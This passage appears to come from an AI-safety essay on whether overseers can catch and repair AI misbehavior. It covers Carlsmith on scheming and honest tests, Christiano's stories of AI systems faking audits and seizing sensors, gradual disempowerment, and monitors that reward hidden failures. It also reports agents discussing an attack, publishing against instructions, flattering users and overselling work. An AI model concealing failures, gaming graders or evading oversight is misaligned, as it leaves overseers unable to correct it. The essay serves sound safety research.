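The argument also doesn't depend on reviewers catching every failure. If they have an independent 1% chance of catching each instance of a failure, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 instances. Once one case is confirmed, the developer knows what to search for.

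This reasoning works if reviewers miss cases by chance, such as when they happen to read other transcripts. But if they don't know enough to recognize a mistake, the 300th instance will look as good to them as the first. The record of repaired failures is also less reassuring than it seems, because it includes only failures that somebody found.

### Why misalignment without scheming is easier to detect

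Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives detailed reasons to worry less about models that don't scheme. By scheming he means doing well in training in order to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AIs. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its own situation and has gone through standard training.

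He compares schemers with models that want only a high reward in the current episode, roughly the stretch of activity that one training score covers. Researchers can give such a model what he calls an honest test. They set up an episode in which misbehavior really earns a reward, tell the model so, and watch what it does. The model has no reason to hold back, because the reward is all it wants. With a schemer, researchers don't know what to offer, and the schemer may decide it will gain more by waiting.

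A model that doesn't care about its training score can be even easier to expose. Suppose an AI research assistant has learned to follow its curiosity for the length of an episode, even when that means being dishonest. Carlsmith expects it to do so openly if researchers give it the chance, even if it knows it will lose reward.

Short-term goals also limit the damage. If a takeover is at least six months away, a model that pursues only this week's reward gains nothing by helping prepare the takeover, and might earn a reward for reporting other AIs that do. It also has no reason to deliberately underperform on tasks people can check, so developers can find out what it can do.

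For these reasons, such models are easier to catch than schemers, but they may still go uncaught. Carlsmith compares the non-schemers' work to buggy software that impresses a non-technical boss, and some of a schemer's work to software that embezzles from the company. A weak supervisor can miss both the bugs and the embezzlement. Carlsmith adds that "humans still need to figure out what tests to run" and be willing to spend the time and effort.

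He also warns that "non-schemers can engage in schemer-like behavior, too". A model that expects people to shut it down in the middle of a task may pretend to be more harmless than it is so it can finish. If the task lasts months, the model's planning may look much like a schemer's. He concludes that "avoiding schemers leaves plenty to worry about", though he would feel substantially better about AI risk if he learned that current training methods don't produce schemers.

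The premise that only schemers hide their misbehavior mostly gets weaker as models become more capable. More capable models take on longer tasks and have more information about who checks their work, so they have more reason to hide something and are better at hiding it. Carlsmith also expects the risk of scheming to increase as models become more powerful.

### Reading the evidence and understanding it

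Evidence of misbehavior helps only if someone looks at it. OpenAI had stored transcripts in which its agents openly discussed attacking Hugging Face, but no monitor was reading them. A company can have such transcripts monitored if it is willing to spend the money. Greater capability makes AI monitors better and cheaper, but it also gives them more to read, and newer models may write down less of their reasoning.

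Spending more money helps less when nobody understands the work. AI critics and debaters can explain mistakes that a person would have missed, but experiments on AI-assisted review suggest that this help shrinks as the gap in skill grows. In his essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gives his impression that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check. If he is right, greater capability is making misbehavior harder to recognize in hard-to-check work, even as better tools make it easier to recognize in mathematics and some kinds of code.

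Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects this problem to spread. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says the most likely risk scenarios involve a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

### Measures that drift away from what people want

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how people could get into that position without anyone intending it. He points out that trial and error works for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many messages on a voter and keep the ones that win him over, but it can't find out this way whether its candidate would help create the kind of society the voter wants. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies for achieving whatever people can measure.

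One of his examples is the difference between preventing crime and reducing reported crime. Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of policing and judges it by the number of reported crimes. At first the number falls mainly because there is less crime. Once the system has used up the easy ways to prevent crime, discouraging people from reporting a burglary may be easier than preventing one, so further optimization pushes the system toward discouraging reports. The city notices, adds a survey of residents and bans a few of these tactics.

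Christiano expects repairs like these to work for a while. But as the system gets more complex, he thinks people will no longer be able to work out what is wrong with their measures. They will give that job to AI as well, and will have to judge its repairs by another measure, which can drift in the same way. Eventually, millions of systems that each pursue some simple goal will oppose attempts at reform.

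By then the policing system hides things from the public because doing so improves its score. It doesn't need a secret long-term goal to do this. So a system optimized strongly enough for a flawed measure can conceal things without scheming in Carlsmith's sense, which is another problem for the first premise.

There may also be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In Christiano's scenario, people really get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree about whether things are going well. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

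His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a harder test of the optimistic argument, because the people in it do most of what the argument relies on them to do. AI systems run factories, investments and defense, and people judge the systems' decisions by results because they can no longer follow the reasoning. People discover some early failures. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an AI-run factory conspires with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting the city's communications so that everything looks fine.

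People fix each of these failures. They penalize the adviser once they discover the fraud, correct the auditors' figures, and use satellites to check on the city. The models learn to avoid anything that people will later recognize as fraud. People then add more auditors to check the first ones and a hundred more cameras, but AI systems increasingly design and build these safeguards.

Warnings from watchdog models about hidden dangers at first lead to real changes. Later, nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be skeptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. Finally, the systems seize the sensors and kill or disempower anyone who would intervene, while every report continues to look perfect.

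Christiano doesn't offer this story as a forecast, since it assumes that alignment is harder than he expects, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each. It also leaves out alignment research, although he thinks a huge amount would be going on, much of it with AI help. In a comment on the 2019 essay, he says his median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

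Carl Shulman argues in another comment that the middle of such a scenario is unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo much of the earlier manipulation. If they had lost the power to do that, they would eventually lose nearly all control. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* also questions whether the 2019 scenario is likely enough to worry about. Its summary identifies an important assumption, that machine learning favors easily measured goals much more strongly than people and their institutions already do.

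The flattering GPT-4o update and its repair fit the early part of Christiano's account, and research agents that oversell their work may fit it too. But successful repairs can't show that he is wrong, because he also expects them at this stage. His account and the optimistic one make different predictions only for work where people can no longer judge the repairs.

### When harm becomes irreversible

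People catch a failure in time only if

$$\text{discovery lag}+\text{time to correct it}<\text{time until the harm is irreversible}$$

The time available to respond varies widely. OpenAI had several days to deal with the GPT-4o update, but when its long-running model published a result against instructions, the harm became irreversible almost immediately.

Large failures might also come without much warning. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano worries that society may not respond seriously until it gets a clear warning. If people fix small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one. In an interview on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, he describes a future in which AI systems do almost everything and are much more powerful than people. People then can't roll back the changes, because the systems don't want them to and can stop them.

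*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. Incremental progress gradually erodes their influence over the main systems of society until they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

For example, a city council might let an AI system draft its budget. In the first year, the finance staff compare the draft with their own. Ten years later, the council has cut most of those jobs, and the remaining staff can't follow the drafts. The council can still vote against the budget, but it has no alternative and nobody who could write one. The system did what the council asked every year, so even a perfect monitor for misbehavior would have flagged nothing.

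*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. The council isn't in that position if it can hire and train a new finance team. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, so heavy use of AI alone doesn't show that they are losing control.

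*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline so subtly that people don't notice until they have already given up their authority. It suggests tracking that control over time. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents. If so, the early stages of delegation may look like ordinary gains in productivity.

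*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who write about gradual scenarios, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash or a public backlash could interrupt that progress and give people a chance to take decisions back, though a crisis could also make them rely more on the systems they have. The paper on military AI is sympathetic to the gradual scenario but says it still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. Without one, researchers will struggle to say what evidence would count against it. For now, the scenario is more convincing as a demonstration that harm can become irreversible without any obvious event than as a prediction.

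As AI becomes more capable, better monitors can discover misbehavior sooner, and AI can help with repairs. But faster agents do more before anyone responds, and people who depend on them find it harder to stop using them. In his 2021 story, Christiano guesses that it might take 3 to 30 years to get from a "kind of weird" world to extremely rapid change. He finds the story much less frightening if progress is slow, mostly because people would have time to solve these problems.

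### Removing the failure or only its visible part

Suppose people notice a failure in time and the developer trains the model against it. That may remove the cause, or only the versions of the failure that reviewers can see. In this invented example, a monitor catches 90% of conspicuous failures and 5% of subtle ones:

| Failures per 10,000 tasks | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
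| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 73 |
| After removing most of the cause | 10 | 2 | 12 | 9.1 |
| After removing mostly the visible part | 6 | 74 | 80 | 9.1 |

The monitor's flags fall by about 88% in both cases, so a developer who sees only the flags can't tell whether the model now fails 12 times or 80.

The same thing can happen even if nobody trains the model on the flags. Greenblatt points out that companies select training processes that produce models with better behavior in deployment. This favors models that really behave well, but it also favors models, such as schemers, that cheat in training and don't show it in everyday use. An effort to get rid of undisguised misbehavior could therefore select for the disguised kind. Greenblatt says that some training techniques might significantly reduce this risk.

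A footnote in Carlsmith's report gives a similar warning about honest tests. If developers simply train away whatever bad behavior a test exposes, the model may become more careful about when it reveals its goals. For example, it might learn to tamper with its reward only when it thinks people won't find out later.

Even when every repair is genuine, the failures that remain are increasingly the ones that reviewers are bad at finding. Suppose a model starts with 80 conspicuous and 20 subtle kinds of failure, and in each round of review the developer permanently eliminates 90% of the conspicuous kinds and 5% of the subtle ones. After three rounds, the number left is

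$$80\times 0.1^3+20\times 0.95^3\approx 17$$

and nearly all of them are subtle. The model is much better than it was, but a fourth round would find only about one of the 17, which could easily give the impression that the work was almost finished.

Developers may also recognize a problem and fail to solve it. Greenblatt imagines a future he calls "Slopolis", in which highly capable models produce poor work that looks good in areas where checking is hard. He thinks people could probably notice this but might struggle to fix it. Companies have a strong commercial reason to get good data for tasks that are useful to them and fairly easy to verify, but the resulting improvements might not carry over to safety research that is harder to check.

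As AI graders become more capable, they could recognize more of the subtle failures and help researchers trace their causes, which would make real repairs easier. But more capable models can also find more ways to satisfy a flawed grader, so superficial repairs may become more likely too. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether graders improve as fast as the models they grade.

To tell a real repair from a superficial one, a developer needs a check that played no part in training or choosing the model. Experts could spend several days reviewing each task in a random sample from before and after the repair, without knowing which tasks came from which period. In the monitor example, if they found every failure, their count would drop from 100 to 12 after a real repair, but only to 80 after a superficial one. The developer could also give the model tasks with hidden answers and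 compare how often it claims success with how often it succeeds.

A real repair should also reduce related failures that nobody trained against. A model that has learned to be honest about its work, and not just to avoid one kind of false claim about software tests, should also become more honest about which papers it has read. OpenAI reports safer behavior in later use of its long-running model, which is some evidence of this, though the report depends on what the monitors and users noticed.

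Researchers could study the question by training one copy of a model against a weak monitor and another against a strong one, then having experts examine both. If the first copy's failures had mostly become harder to see, the experts would find many that the weak monitor missed. Developers would have to keep creating new checks, because each time they use one to choose between models, they start selecting for failures it misses.
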